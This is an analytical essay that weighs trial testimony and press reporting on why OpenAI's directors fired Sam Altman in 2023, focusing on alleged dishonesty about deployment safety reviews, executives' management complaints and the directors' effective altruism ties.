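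### Sutskever's testimony

Sutskever's deposition suggests that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but compiled the memo only when the directors asked for it, whereas Reuters reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman. At the trial, Sutskever said he had discussed Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time".

He waited because he did not think the board would agree. He told lawyers he had been waiting for a majority of directors to be "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after several directors had left. So we do not need a dramatic event, such as a scientific breakthrough or a reckless product launch, to explain why the board acted in November 2023.

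ChatGPT's commercial success probably wasn't what first turned Sutskever against Altman, which makes one popular version of the safety dispute less likely. If Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, he started by about November 2022, and ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month. Its success could still have made him more determined to remove Altman.

At the trial, Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", but Farrow and Marantz quote a narrower conclusion of his, that such conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". The two statements are compatible, since Sutskever may have thought that lying would damage any difficult project and cared most about the damage to the effort to build safe AGI. In both, he was objecting to how Altman treated people, not to a planned release.

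The change in Sutskever's views is better evidence that the safety stakes mattered to him. A former employee told Farrow and Marantz that he had once considered catastrophic risks from AI legitimate but remote. As he came to believe that AGI was near, he became much more worried, and told an all-staff meeting that within a few years nearly everyone at the company would have to work on safety. His doubts about Altman grew over the same period. We would expect this if he was judging Altman's conduct by its risk to safety, because the same conduct would have seemed worse as AGI seemed closer. But he was also collecting more complaints from Murati during this period, and these could have increased his doubts on their own.

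By 2025 he sounded more resigned. He testified that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that the choice would be like choosing between politicians. He might have come to think that Altman was no worse than the likely alternatives, but we should not assume that he thought so in 2023, when he was trying to remove Altman.

### Murati's testimony and her 2022 complaints

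Murati had no vote, but according to Field, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

Some of the complaints were more than a year old. Murati wrote in a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently shared with Altman, that constant panic about projects and people was creating "chaos and churn". She complained that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything quickly, because people were repeatedly pressured to change priorities. She also objected to Altman raising his concerns about her work with others instead of with her.

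Murati thought that the pursuit of revenue was distracting OpenAI from what users wanted, but she did not argue that it was making the company's models dangerous. Her complaint would be an unusual one from someone who wanted fewer or slower product launches. Parts of this document do resemble the popular story of a chief executive racing to make money. Murati wrote that the company's most frequently mentioned goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman did not think it mattered how OpenAI got there. In her deposition, GeekWire reports, she said he had told her the target was important for keeping Microsoft's investment.

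Her proposed solutions were also about management. Altman often told her that OpenAI was not moving fast enough, but also that he might be wrong because he did not know what was going on. She asked him to get better information from her before stepping in, but did not ask him to slow down.

When lawyers questioned her about her criticisms, Murati stood by them and said her concerns were "completely management related". She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her ability to do her job. This is strong evidence that her dispute with him was not about safety, because she ran OpenAI's safety work and would have been well placed to raise safety concerns.

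It is weaker evidence against safety-related dishonesty. Murati also testified that Altman had not told her the truth about whether a new model could bypass a safety review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She may have seen this as another example of Altman making her job harder, but a director who heard the same story could have seen it as a safety problem. She might also have used the phrase to describe only the 2022 document, which predates the dispute over the review.

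### Toner's and McCauley's testimony

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. According to Fortune (2026), she blamed the firing on a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She also accused him of manipulating the board's processes. In the testimony reported, she did not say that she disagreed with him about how fast to develop AI.

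Some of her doubts did not come from Sutskever. He testified that he had not spoken with Toner or McCauley very often in 2023 before these discussions. Farrow and Marantz write that the two women saw his memos as confirming what they already believed, that Altman's job gave him responsibility for the future of humanity and that he could not be trusted with it. If this is accurate, it clearly shows that they thought safety was at stake. But the reporters are summarizing, and they do not attribute the wording to either director.

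The directors' sworn comments on ChatGPT are a good test of what bothered them, because its launch could easily have caused a dispute over safety. McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner thought this showed that OpenAI lacked adequate processes for decisions with a "material impact on the mission". Both were complaining about the board's lack of information. Neither is reported to have said that ChatGPT was unsafe or that Altman had launched it too early, though that would have been a more memorable accusation.

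McCauley also testified about a culture of lying at OpenAI. Of all the sworn witnesses, she came closest to describing safety as what was at stake in the firing, because she linked the board's distrust of Altman to the rising stakes for AI safety. But she was testifying at a trial about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so she had a particular reason to connect the firing with that mission.

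A few emails from before the vote suggest that at least some directors had also heard complaints about OpenAI's priorities. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, wrote to members of the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He thought that it was putting products and revenue first and safety third. This is probably the best documentary evidence that there was a safety dispute, because it shows that directors had heard this complaint from someone who knew the subject.

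But Leike was not a director, and the directors may not have agreed with him or later fired Altman for this reason. McCauley wrote to her fellow directors, perhaps in response to other incidents, that the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny". She was proposing to watch the company more closely, not to slow it down. Leike's warning could still have contributed to the firing by making directors more alert to falsehoods.

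### Altman's explanation

In a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed Altman to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told Farrow and Marantz that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he did not recall saying this and might have meant that he tried to be a unifying force. One director took it as an admission that he lied to people and did not intend to stop.

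Altman told Farrow and Marantz that people criticised him because he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", particularly early in his career. This is much milder than "lying", but the two accusations could easily describe the same events. A manager who hates conflict may tell two rivals for a job what each hopes to hear, and both will feel deceived when they compare what they were told. Sutskever made nearly the same criticism when he complained that Altman told people what they wanted to hear.

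Altman had an incentive to describe his faults as mildly as possible. He could also have blamed the directors by saying, as some of his allies did, that they fired him because they were frightened of AI. He talked about his own behaviour instead, which is some evidence that the directors had complained to him about it.

Altman disputed some of the details. In the lawsuit, he described ChatGPT as a "research preview" that used existing technology, and said the board had been talking for months about building a chat product. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about the launch. He disagreed with Toner and McCauley here about what the board knew and needed to know, not about whether the launch was safe.

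### Private messages

Two private remarks link the directors' distrust of Altman to AGI. During the discussions that led to the firing, Sutskever told another director that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". Murati wrote in a text message that the directors did not want Altman's "hand on agi".

The remarks were made at different times by different people, and Murati was describing the views of the directors as a group. The phrase "finger on the button" comes from nuclear weapons. People use it to say that a politician is too rash or too dishonest to have such power, and they can say this even if they support the politician's defence policy. Sutskever similarly objected to Altman himself, not to any particular plan of his.

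The remarks best fit the explanation that the directors thought Altman was dishonest and that this mattered because of AI safety. If they had mainly disagreed with him about safety, we would expect private complaints about a launch, a deadline or a lack of testing. If AI had been irrelevant to their decision, we would expect complaints about lying with no mention of AGI. We have only one sentence from each person, though, and Farrow and Marantz relied on someone else's account of what Sutskever said.

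Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a different explanation in an email to colleagues early on Sunday 19 November. He wrote that the company's "best understanding" was that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss, Sam, over a variety of issues". *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of the email.

Scott attributes the firing to a deteriorating relationship between two people. His "variety of issues" might include safety, but he would probably have named safety if he thought it was the main one. His view deserves some weight because he was writing privately and knew OpenAI's leaders well. But Murati had told him about the firing only minutes before Altman found out, and he was helping Microsoft's communications chief put together an account of events. His boss, Satya Nadella, later testified that he had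 never received a clear explanation for the firing, according to Observer, so Scott was probably working from partial information too.

Even if Scott was right about Sutskever, he explained only one vote. Sutskever's quarrel with Altman could have started the process, and without Sutskever's vote there would probably have been no majority. But the quarrel would not explain why Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo agreed with Sutskever.

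### Sutskever's change of sides

At the trial, Sutskever called his decision to sign the employees' letter a "Hail Mary", meaning a desperate last attempt, and said he had thought the company would be destroyed otherwise. Brockman's wife had also pleaded with Sutskever to reconsider, and he was unhappy that other directors were open to a merger with Anthropic.

Someone can regret a decision because of its consequences and still think the reasons for it were good, so Sutskever's reversal does not mean that his original complaints were not serious. He has not withdrawn them. In 2025 he confirmed that he had believed what he wrote about Altman's lying, and at the trial he again described conduct that he thought damaging to OpenAI.

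His reversal suggests that he did not expect Altman to cause an imminent catastrophe, since he apparently thought losing OpenAI was worse than having someone he distrusted lead it. This counts against an extreme version of the safety-dispute explanation. The reversal is consistent with the other explanations, including the one in which safety was at stake, because he might have thought AGI would be in even worse hands if OpenAI collapsed.

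Money might also have influenced him. He owned about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board fired Altman, Heath notes, and they could have lost most of their value if the staff had left for Microsoft. When lawyers asked whether this had worried him on the Saturday after the firing, he said it had not. We cannot check that, but his original vote is more impressive because it put those shares at risk.

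### How far to trust the witnesses

Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, but they can still choose which of their reasons to emphasise. Many of the lawyers' questions to Sutskever were about who had sent him a screenshot or whether he had checked a story. These questions were useful for attacking the directors' competence, but not for establishing why they fired Altman.

Sutskever still had a large financial interest in OpenAI when he testified. Observer reports that his shares had risen to about $7 billion by May 2026. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Musk was seeking well over $100 billion in damages, so Sutskever could have lost money if he had helped Musk prove that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. This gave him a reason to avoid saying that he had fired Altman for neglecting safety. Murati's incentives were different because she was running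 another AI company by then. Toner and McCauley had never held equity in OpenAI, but they had their reputations to protect.

The memo is the best check on these biases because Sutskever wrote it months before Musk sued and years before his own testimony, and he expected only three people to read it. Its first accusation was that Altman lied, so Sutskever did not invent the complaint about honesty to protect his shares, and his later testimony cannot have been mere hindsight.

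Sutskever's testimony leaves the memo's accuracy uncertain. He admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people named in it because it "didn't occur" to him. Murati told him the story about Y Combinator, which she had heard from Brad Lightcap, and he included it without checking with Lightcap. He suggested people for the directors to talk to but did not know whether any director had done so. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not say that any new facts had changed his view.

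Relying on secondhand knowledge may have made the decision unfair to Altman, but the directors' reasons could still have been their real ones. We should not, however, count each account of the lying as separate confirmation, because Murati was a source for several of them. She testified about it herself and supplied the material for Sutskever's memo, and both the memo and her conversations with the directors helped to convince Toner.

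## Alleged false statements about safety reviews

Three of the complaints about Altman's honesty concern the deployment safety board, which had to approve OpenAI's most capable models before release. He allegedly told the directors that the safety board had approved features of GPT-4 when it had not. He also allegedly failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Mira Murati testified that he wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from review. If dishonesty about safety helped cause the firing, these were probably the incidents that mattered.

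News reports often call both the safety board and OpenAI's directors "the board", which makes the incidents harder to follow. The safety board reviewed models, while the directors governed the company and could fire its chief executive.

### How the deployment safety board worked

OpenAI ran the safety board jointly with Microsoft, and both companies described it in documents for the UK's AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023. Microsoft (2023) wrote that they had set up the safety board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. OpenAI (2023) added that the safety board approved decisions "by either party" to deploy such models, so in theory neither company could release one alone. The safety board had no say over earlier steps, such as whether to train a model.

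For each review, teams at the two companies prepared detailed records of how they had identified, measured and dealt with the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Outside experts also evaluated some models. Part of the purpose was to find out what a model could do, which developers often don't know in advance.

Approval did not mean that a finished product was safe. Microsoft carried out a separate review after it had built the model into a product and could add more safeguards.

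Neither company's description of the safety board named the board's members or mentioned any duty to report to OpenAI's directors. The directors who did not work at OpenAI would therefore have depended largely on Altman and his staff to learn what the safety board had decided.

The process was also new. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for a review, and a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told Roose (2024) that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. So the rules may have been unclear in 2022, which gives Altman some excuse for mistakes about what the safety board had approved. It is less of an excuse for the GPT-4 Turbo episode the following year.

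Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, told Roose that safety procedures such as these reviews rarely seemed to slow anything down.

Some reports of the 2026 trial run the incidents together, although they differ in almost every detail:

| | GPT-4 features | India test | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Winter 2022 | Late 2022 | 2023 |
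| What Altman allegedly did | Made a false statement | Said nothing | Made a false statement |
| Whom he allegedly misled | The directors | The directors | Murati |
| How the directors reportedly found out | Toner asked for documents | An employee told McCauley | Sutskever's memo |
| Did users get an unreviewed model? | No evidence of it | Yes | No |

### The GPT-4 features

In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to an extract from Keach Hagey's book, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Helen Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one of them.

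Farrow and Marantz give a similar account. They date the meeting to December 2022 and write that Toner asked for documentation of the approvals and found none for the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant. This fits Hagey's count of two unapproved features out of three, although both accounts may come from the same former directors.

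People understandably thought these features controversial. A customer who can retrain a model might weaken its safeguards, deliberately or by accident, and people might trust a personal assistant with a lot of private information. But there is no report that OpenAI released either feature without approval. Farrow and Marantz write that neither this lapse nor the one in India caused a security crisis.

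This is the most damaging of the three allegations against Altman because he made a specific statement to the directors, and Toner could check it against documents instead of relying on a disgruntled colleague's word.

Altman might still have made an honest mistake, such as repeating what a member of staff told him or confusing a review in progress with a completed one. But the mistake would be convenient, since the directors were most likely to worry about the features that lacked approval. Altman does not appear to have answered this allegation publicly in any detail. When The Verge asked him in November 2023, soon after his reinstatement, why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them", according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026).

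### The India test

In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Kokotajlo told Roose that some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. He said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He also said that the safety board found out only from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and that it then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

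The test had probably started by late November 2022. Fortune (2023) reported that on 23 November a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him he was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were genuine.

Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's claims. Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and NZ Herald's version of Roose's article includes this denial. After the article came out, Shaw said Microsoft had looked again and found a "small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of GPT-4. (A flight is a trial on a limited number of users.) He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but said the board approved it later.

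This is the best-established of the three incidents because Microsoft, the company responsible, has admitted that it skipped a review. That admission does not show whether Altman misled anyone about the skipped review.

The directors reportedly found out by chance. As Tasha McCauley was leaving the December 2022 meeting at which Altman had vouched for the GPT-4 features, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Farrow and Marantz write that Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. They describe the model as an early version of ChatGPT, but Microsoft's admission makes clear that it was an early GPT-4. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told Farrow and Marantz that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

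Altman's silence would be dishonest only if he knew about the test and understood that it had broken the rules. He probably knew, since word had reached ordinary employees, but nobody has published a document that proves it. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi, who firmly defends the directors' decision, writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test. That goes further than Microsoft's admission, which doesn't establish whether anyone at OpenAI agreed to the test in advance.

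There is also some evidence that OpenAI was more cautious than Microsoft. Warren, in *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*, cites a 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing. If the report is right, the India test is poor evidence that Altman was rushing out dangerous products, and better evidence that he did not tell the directors when a safety process had failed.

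The test itself seems to have posed little danger. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified at the trial that the model did not present a huge risk. She objected because she wanted OpenAI to set "strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). The review might not have prevented much either. Sydney became notorious in February 2023 for a disturbing conversation with Roose, even though, by Shaw's account, the version released that winter had been through a review.

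TechCrunch calls the India test one of the "red flags" that led the directors to fire Altman. This is plausible, but TechCrunch does not quote a director saying so. It also places the test after Sutskever's and Murati's complaints about Altman's management, although the directors heard most of those complaints in autumn 2023, almost a year after the test. TechCrunch may have confused the test with the GPT-4 Turbo episode, which fits that order of events much better.

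### GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4, Altman told Murati that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel. According to Farrow and Marantz, he replied on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

Murati described this exchange in a sworn deposition, which the court heard on 6 May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she said "No". Peters reports that she had found a "misalignment" between the two men's accounts and had made sure the model went through the safety board, to be safe. Harrison Dupré reports that when a lawyer asked in the same deposition whether she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest by autumn 2023, she answered "Not always".

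Peters does not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo, based on the New Yorker investigation, and Hagey also names that model.

Altman's statement was almost certainly untrue. Kwon was the best person to say what OpenAI's lawyers had decided, and he wrote his message at the time, before anyone had been fired or sued. It is harder to know whether Altman was lying. Kwon used the word "impression", which people often use to describe a misunderstanding, and Murati could testify only that the statement was wrong, not that Altman knew it was. Altman might have mistaken a lawyer's casual remark for a formal decision.

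A representative of OpenAI told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal". This view has some merit, since the safety board had already reviewed GPT-4 and reasonable people could disagree about whether an updated version needed another review. Even thezvi thinks that skipping it was "not crazy", but he considers Altman's statement about the lawyers unacceptable whether or not a review was needed.

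But if the case for skipping the review was good, Altman could have made it openly. His claim that the lawyers had already decided would have ended the discussion if Murati hadn't checked it. Because she did, what he said did not make the users of GPT-4 Turbo any less safe.

This episode is more closely connected to the vote than the other two. It is almost certainly the lie about a safety review that Sutskever alleged on page 4 of his memo, so all four voters probably knew about the allegation in the weeks before they fired Altman.

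However, Altman made the statement to an executive, not to the directors. The directors publicly accused him of a lack of candour "in his communications with the board", and the GPT-4 Turbo episode fits that accusation only if he also misled them about it. They might have seen the episode mainly as confirmation that he was no more candid with his staff than with them.

### Toner's charge

Toner said on the TED AI Show that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She did not describe the occasions.

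The known incidents only partly support her charge. The India test was a failure to inform the directors, which is different from giving them inaccurate information, and Altman made his statement about GPT-4 Turbo to Murati rather than to the directors. Only the meeting about the GPT-4 features fits the charge exactly, although he allegedly vouched for two unapproved features there.

Toner may have been counting anything that left the directors with a false picture. She may also have known of other incidents, since she said that she could not share all her examples. Outsiders cannot tell which, so we should be cautious about her claim that it happened repeatedly, though the evidence that it happened at least once is much stronger.

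Her remark that OpenAI had few formal safety processes also matters, because a false report about one check does more harm when there are few others. In 2022 the safety board was apparently one of the few formal checks OpenAI had, so a director who could not trust reports about it had little else to rely on.

### Why the complaint is about both candour and safety

If Altman knowingly told the directors that the safety board had approved a feature when it had not, that would have been dishonest, and they would have had good reason to object however safe the feature was. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as a paid expert for Musk, took this view of safety rules in general, saying, "What matters is the process issue."

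But such a report also makes it harder for the directors to judge risk. Suppose the safety board approves 90% of features. If the chief executive always reports its decisions honestly, the directors can be certain that a feature he describes as approved really has approval. If he instead describes every feature as approved, they should think there is a 90% chance that it has approval, which is what they would have thought if he had said nothing. If he conceals half of the refusals, the chance is

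0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.947,

or about 95%. The directors cannot know which kind of chief executive they have unless they check, as Toner did. Once they catch him in one false report, they also have to wonder about all the earlier ones.

The three incidents concern safety, but they are very weak evidence that the board and Altman disagreed about it. Even a director who wanted OpenAI to move faster than Altman did would need to know which models had passed a review.

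McCauley's testimony fits this explanation well. She told the court that the directors' job was to oversee the for-profit company and that "our primary way to do that was being called into question". She was talking about information in general, not only information about safety reviews.

If Kokotajlo is right that the safety board's reviews rarely slowed anything down, an approval may have been close to a formality, and a false report of one would have concealed little about risk from the directors. That would make the incidents less important for safety, though no less dishonest. However, at least some people at OpenAI took the process seriously. Toner asked for the approval documents, and Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo for review when she could have taken Altman's word for it.

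### Safety reviews and financial accounts

A comparable case is a chief executive who tells the directors that the company has $500 million in the bank when it has $200 million. This is dishonest, and it is dangerous because the directors might approve spending that the company cannot afford. If they fired him, we would normally say it was for lying about the accounts rather than over a disagreement about financial strategy, but it would be odd to say that the firing had nothing to do with money.

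By the same reasoning, if the directors fired Altman partly for false statements about safety reviews, it is misleading to say either that they fired him over how fast to develop AI or that safety had nothing to do with it.

The cases differ in two ways. First, false financial accounts are usually easier to detect than false statements about safety reviews, because banks, outside auditors and investors all have their own records. Microsoft knew independently what the safety board had decided, but it also wanted to release products and had itself skipped the review in India, so the directors could hardly treat it as an independent auditor. They learned about the skipped review because an employee happened to speak to McCauley.

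The other difference is the board's purpose. OpenAI's directors had a duty to humanity, so a false report about a safety review was arguably as serious for them as false accounts would be for a bank's directors. This gave them a reason to treat it more severely than a false statement about who would lead a research project.

Like the alleged false statements about safety reviews, Altman's alleged silence about owning the OpenAI Startup Fund kept the directors from making a judgment their role required, in this case whether he had a conflict of interest. So dishonesty about matters other than safety also interfered with their oversight.

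### Whether the other falsehoods would have been enough

These incidents were a but-for cause of the firing if the four directors would not have voted to fire Altman had he been fully honest about safety reviews but otherwise behaved the same way.

The best argument that the directors would still have fired Altman is that he allegedly lied in an attempt to remove one of them. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board because of an article Toner had written, but McCauley had not said this. Thezvi considers this enough on its own to require Altman's dismissal, because a chief executive who deceives directors about one another is trying to take control of the people who are supposed to supervise him.

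This lie also affected three of the four voters personally. Sutskever heard it, McCauley was falsely presented as its source, and Toner was its target. Each of them had a strong reason to distrust Altman that did not depend on any safety review. (The episode is not completely separate from safety, because Toner's paper contained some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. But the directors could object to the lie without agreeing with the paper.)

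The timing supports this argument too. The directors apparently learned about the GPT-4 features and the India test around the end of 2022, and they kept Altman for almost another year. If they had found those incidents intolerable, they would probably have acted sooner, although Sutskever testified that he had been waiting for a more favourable board. Much of what the directors heard in autumn 2023 was about management. Thezvi also writes that Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman after a quarrel about the direction of research. Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki that they could set it.

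The best argument on the other side is that the incidents of 2022 changed how the directors interpreted later events. Toner had checked what Altman said against the documents and found it wrong, and McCauley had learned from an employee what Altman had not told her, so both women distrusted him before they saw Sutskever's memos. Without these experiences, they might have concluded from unhappy executives' complaints that OpenAI needed a management coach. They might also have accepted that Altman had misunderstood McCauley's opinion of Toner.

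The other complaints were also easier to excuse individually. When employees heard that Altman had given two people the same project, they did not think it justified firing him. A false statement about a safety review is much harder to dismiss at a company whose mission is to build AI safely. Toner and McCauley seem to have agreed, since they singled out "internal safety protocols" when defending the firing in The Economist.

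If Altman had never made his statement about GPT-4 Turbo, the directors would almost certainly have fired him anyway, because it was one allegation in a 52-page memo and Murati had plenty of other complaints. If the incidents involving the GPT-4 features and the India test hadn't happened either, it is less certain that they would have fired him. Sutskever would probably have voted the same way, since most of the known allegations in his memo had nothing to do with safety reviews. Toner and McCauley would still have had the lie about Toner, the Startup Fund and the executives' complaints as reasons to fire him. Those would probably have been enough, but both directors would have started with a better opinion of Altman. D'Angelo has said too little to guess confidently how he would have voted, and his vote was probably as necessary as theirs.

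## The directors' ties to effective altruism and other circumstantial evidence

Many people who think the directors fired Altman over AI safety point to who the directors were. Two of them had links to effective altruism, and one had just co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with its rival Anthropic. After the firing, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic and hired a chief executive who wanted AI development to slow down. These facts make a safety dispute more plausible, but are weaker evidence than they seem.

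### The movement and the four directors

Effective altruism grew out of attempts in the late 2000s and after to work out which charities do the most good with each dollar. At first, its members mostly recommended fighting poverty and disease, for example by paying for mosquito nets. Some of them then argued that preventing human extinction would do even more good, because it would also protect everyone who might live in the future. They came to see advanced AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction and paid for much of the early research on making it safe. By November 2023 the movement's reputation had also suffered, because a jury had just convicted one of its best-known donors, the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

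Helen Toner worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement, before she moved to Georgetown. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, the year Toner joined. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew about the connection when she became a director.

Tasha McCauley sat on the UK board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The position gave her responsibility within the movement, but we can't infer from it what she thought of any particular OpenAI product.

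Adam D'Angelo's link to effective altruism was indirect, and of a kind common in Silicon Valley. He was a director of Asana, a software company run by Dustin Moskovitz, a former Facebook colleague of his and Open Philanthropy's main funder.

Ilya Sutskever, whose complaints started the process, had no comparable tie to effective altruism, although he was probably at least as worried about AI as the others. Metz, Mickle and Isaac of The New York Times wrote that he was deeply concerned that AI could one day destroy humanity. In July 2023 he had formed a team at OpenAI to keep future "super intelligent" systems under control.

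None of the four gave effective altruism as a reason for the vote in the statements and testimony that have become public. Toner and McCauley have explained their votes at some length without mentioning it, and D'Angelo has barely explained his. The label was already unwelcome inside OpenAI. Two days before the firing, senior staff reportedly worried on Slack that the press would portray them as "a bunch of effective altruists", and one executive wanted more distance from the movement. Sutskever was in the channel.

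### Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner's research centre at Georgetown, CSET, published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had co-written about how governments can tell whether countries and companies developing AI mean what they say. The paper explores the use of "costly signals", which CSET defines as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if they back down. A reckless company can promise to be careful as easily as a careful one can, so a promise alone proves little, but it is easier to believe if the company gives something up.

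The paper describes four kinds of costly signal:

- *Tying hands* means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- *Installment costs* are paid later, such as years of submitting to inspections.
- *Reducible costs* are paid up front but can be recovered over time, such as the cost of making models easier to interpret.

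The trouble came from one of the paper's three case studies, which is about companies that release large language models. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. Anthropic presumably lost users and publicity by waiting, which made the delay a credible signal. The paper said Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT "appeared to spur". According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the paper also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in AI safety that it might have started.

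The criticism in Toner's paper was mainly about ChatGPT's effect on OpenAI's competitors. But a director who held that view might well have wanted OpenAI to be more cautious, so the paper is evidence of what Toner thought.

Altman met Toner to complain about the paper, then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her. Metz and colleagues, whose newspaper saw the email, report that he called the paper dangerous to the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work, though she reportedly told the board she wished she had phrased some things better. Bloomberg reports that she had also emailed the other directors about it and offered to answer their questions.

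Altman had a point, because a regulator could easily take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper problems. But Toner's duty as a director was to OpenAI's mission, which did not obviously require her to protect the company's image.

Sutskever's view of Toner's paper was closer to Altman's. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he calls it "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He remembered that it praised Anthropic but did not remember what it criticised. He said that he had, at least at one point, supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. Given these views, he can hardly have been defending her paper when he voted with her to fire Altman a few weeks later.

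### The attempt to remove Toner

According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, Altman falsely suggested to several directors that the others agreed Toner should resign. He allegedly told some of them that McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley disputed this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

*‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes McCauley's later deposition, in which a lawyer asked whether Altman's misrepresentation of her view was one of the incidents behind the firing, and she said yes. Altman's offer of a public apology during the negotiations suggests that he accepted some of the criticism, though he might have made it only to get his job back.

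The episode looks like a dispute over AI safety because it started with a paper on the subject. Altman tried to force a director off the board after she had criticised OpenAI, and she and her colleagues then fired him.

The firing also looks like a fight over control of the board. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, removing Toner from the six-person board would have needed four votes. Altman, Sutskever and presumably Brockman made three, and McCauley would have been the fourth. If Toner had believed McCauley was against her, she might have resigned without a vote. Altman would then have needed only three votes on the remaining board of five to fill the empty seats, and with Brockman and Sutskever he might have had them.

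Altman had already tried to remove another independent director that year. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large because of Quora's chatbot platform, Poe. This surprised her because the directors had agreed that a conflict was unacceptable only if someone was closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models, and Poe used other companies' models.

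When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director was making communication inside OpenAI difficult. Altman agreed to talk to D'Angelo about this, but Toner later learned that Altman had complained only about Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo because he had become more active in supervising the company.

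We have only Toner's side of this story, and Poe's competition with ChatGPT was a legitimate concern. But if she is right, the attempt to remove her was probably about more than her paper, since D'Angelo had not written one. D'Angelo, whose reasons for his vote are otherwise unclear, would also have had grounds to fear that the board was losing its independence.

Altman would probably have objected just as much if Toner had criticised OpenAI's handling of personal data, because he was worried about the FTC. The other directors would also have resented being misquoted to one another, whatever the subject. The paper's criticism of OpenAI on safety therefore explains how the quarrel began better than it explains the firing. One of Bloomberg's sources said that directors had started discussing removing Altman earlier in the autumn, so the episode may only have strengthened an existing case against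 him.

### The empty board seats

The dispute over new directors is better evidence of a disagreement about safety. After Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left the board in 2023, the remaining six directors could not agree on replacements. Metz and colleagues report that the directors vetted four candidates for one seat and then reached a stalemate, which hardened the divide between the other four and the pair of Altman and Brockman.

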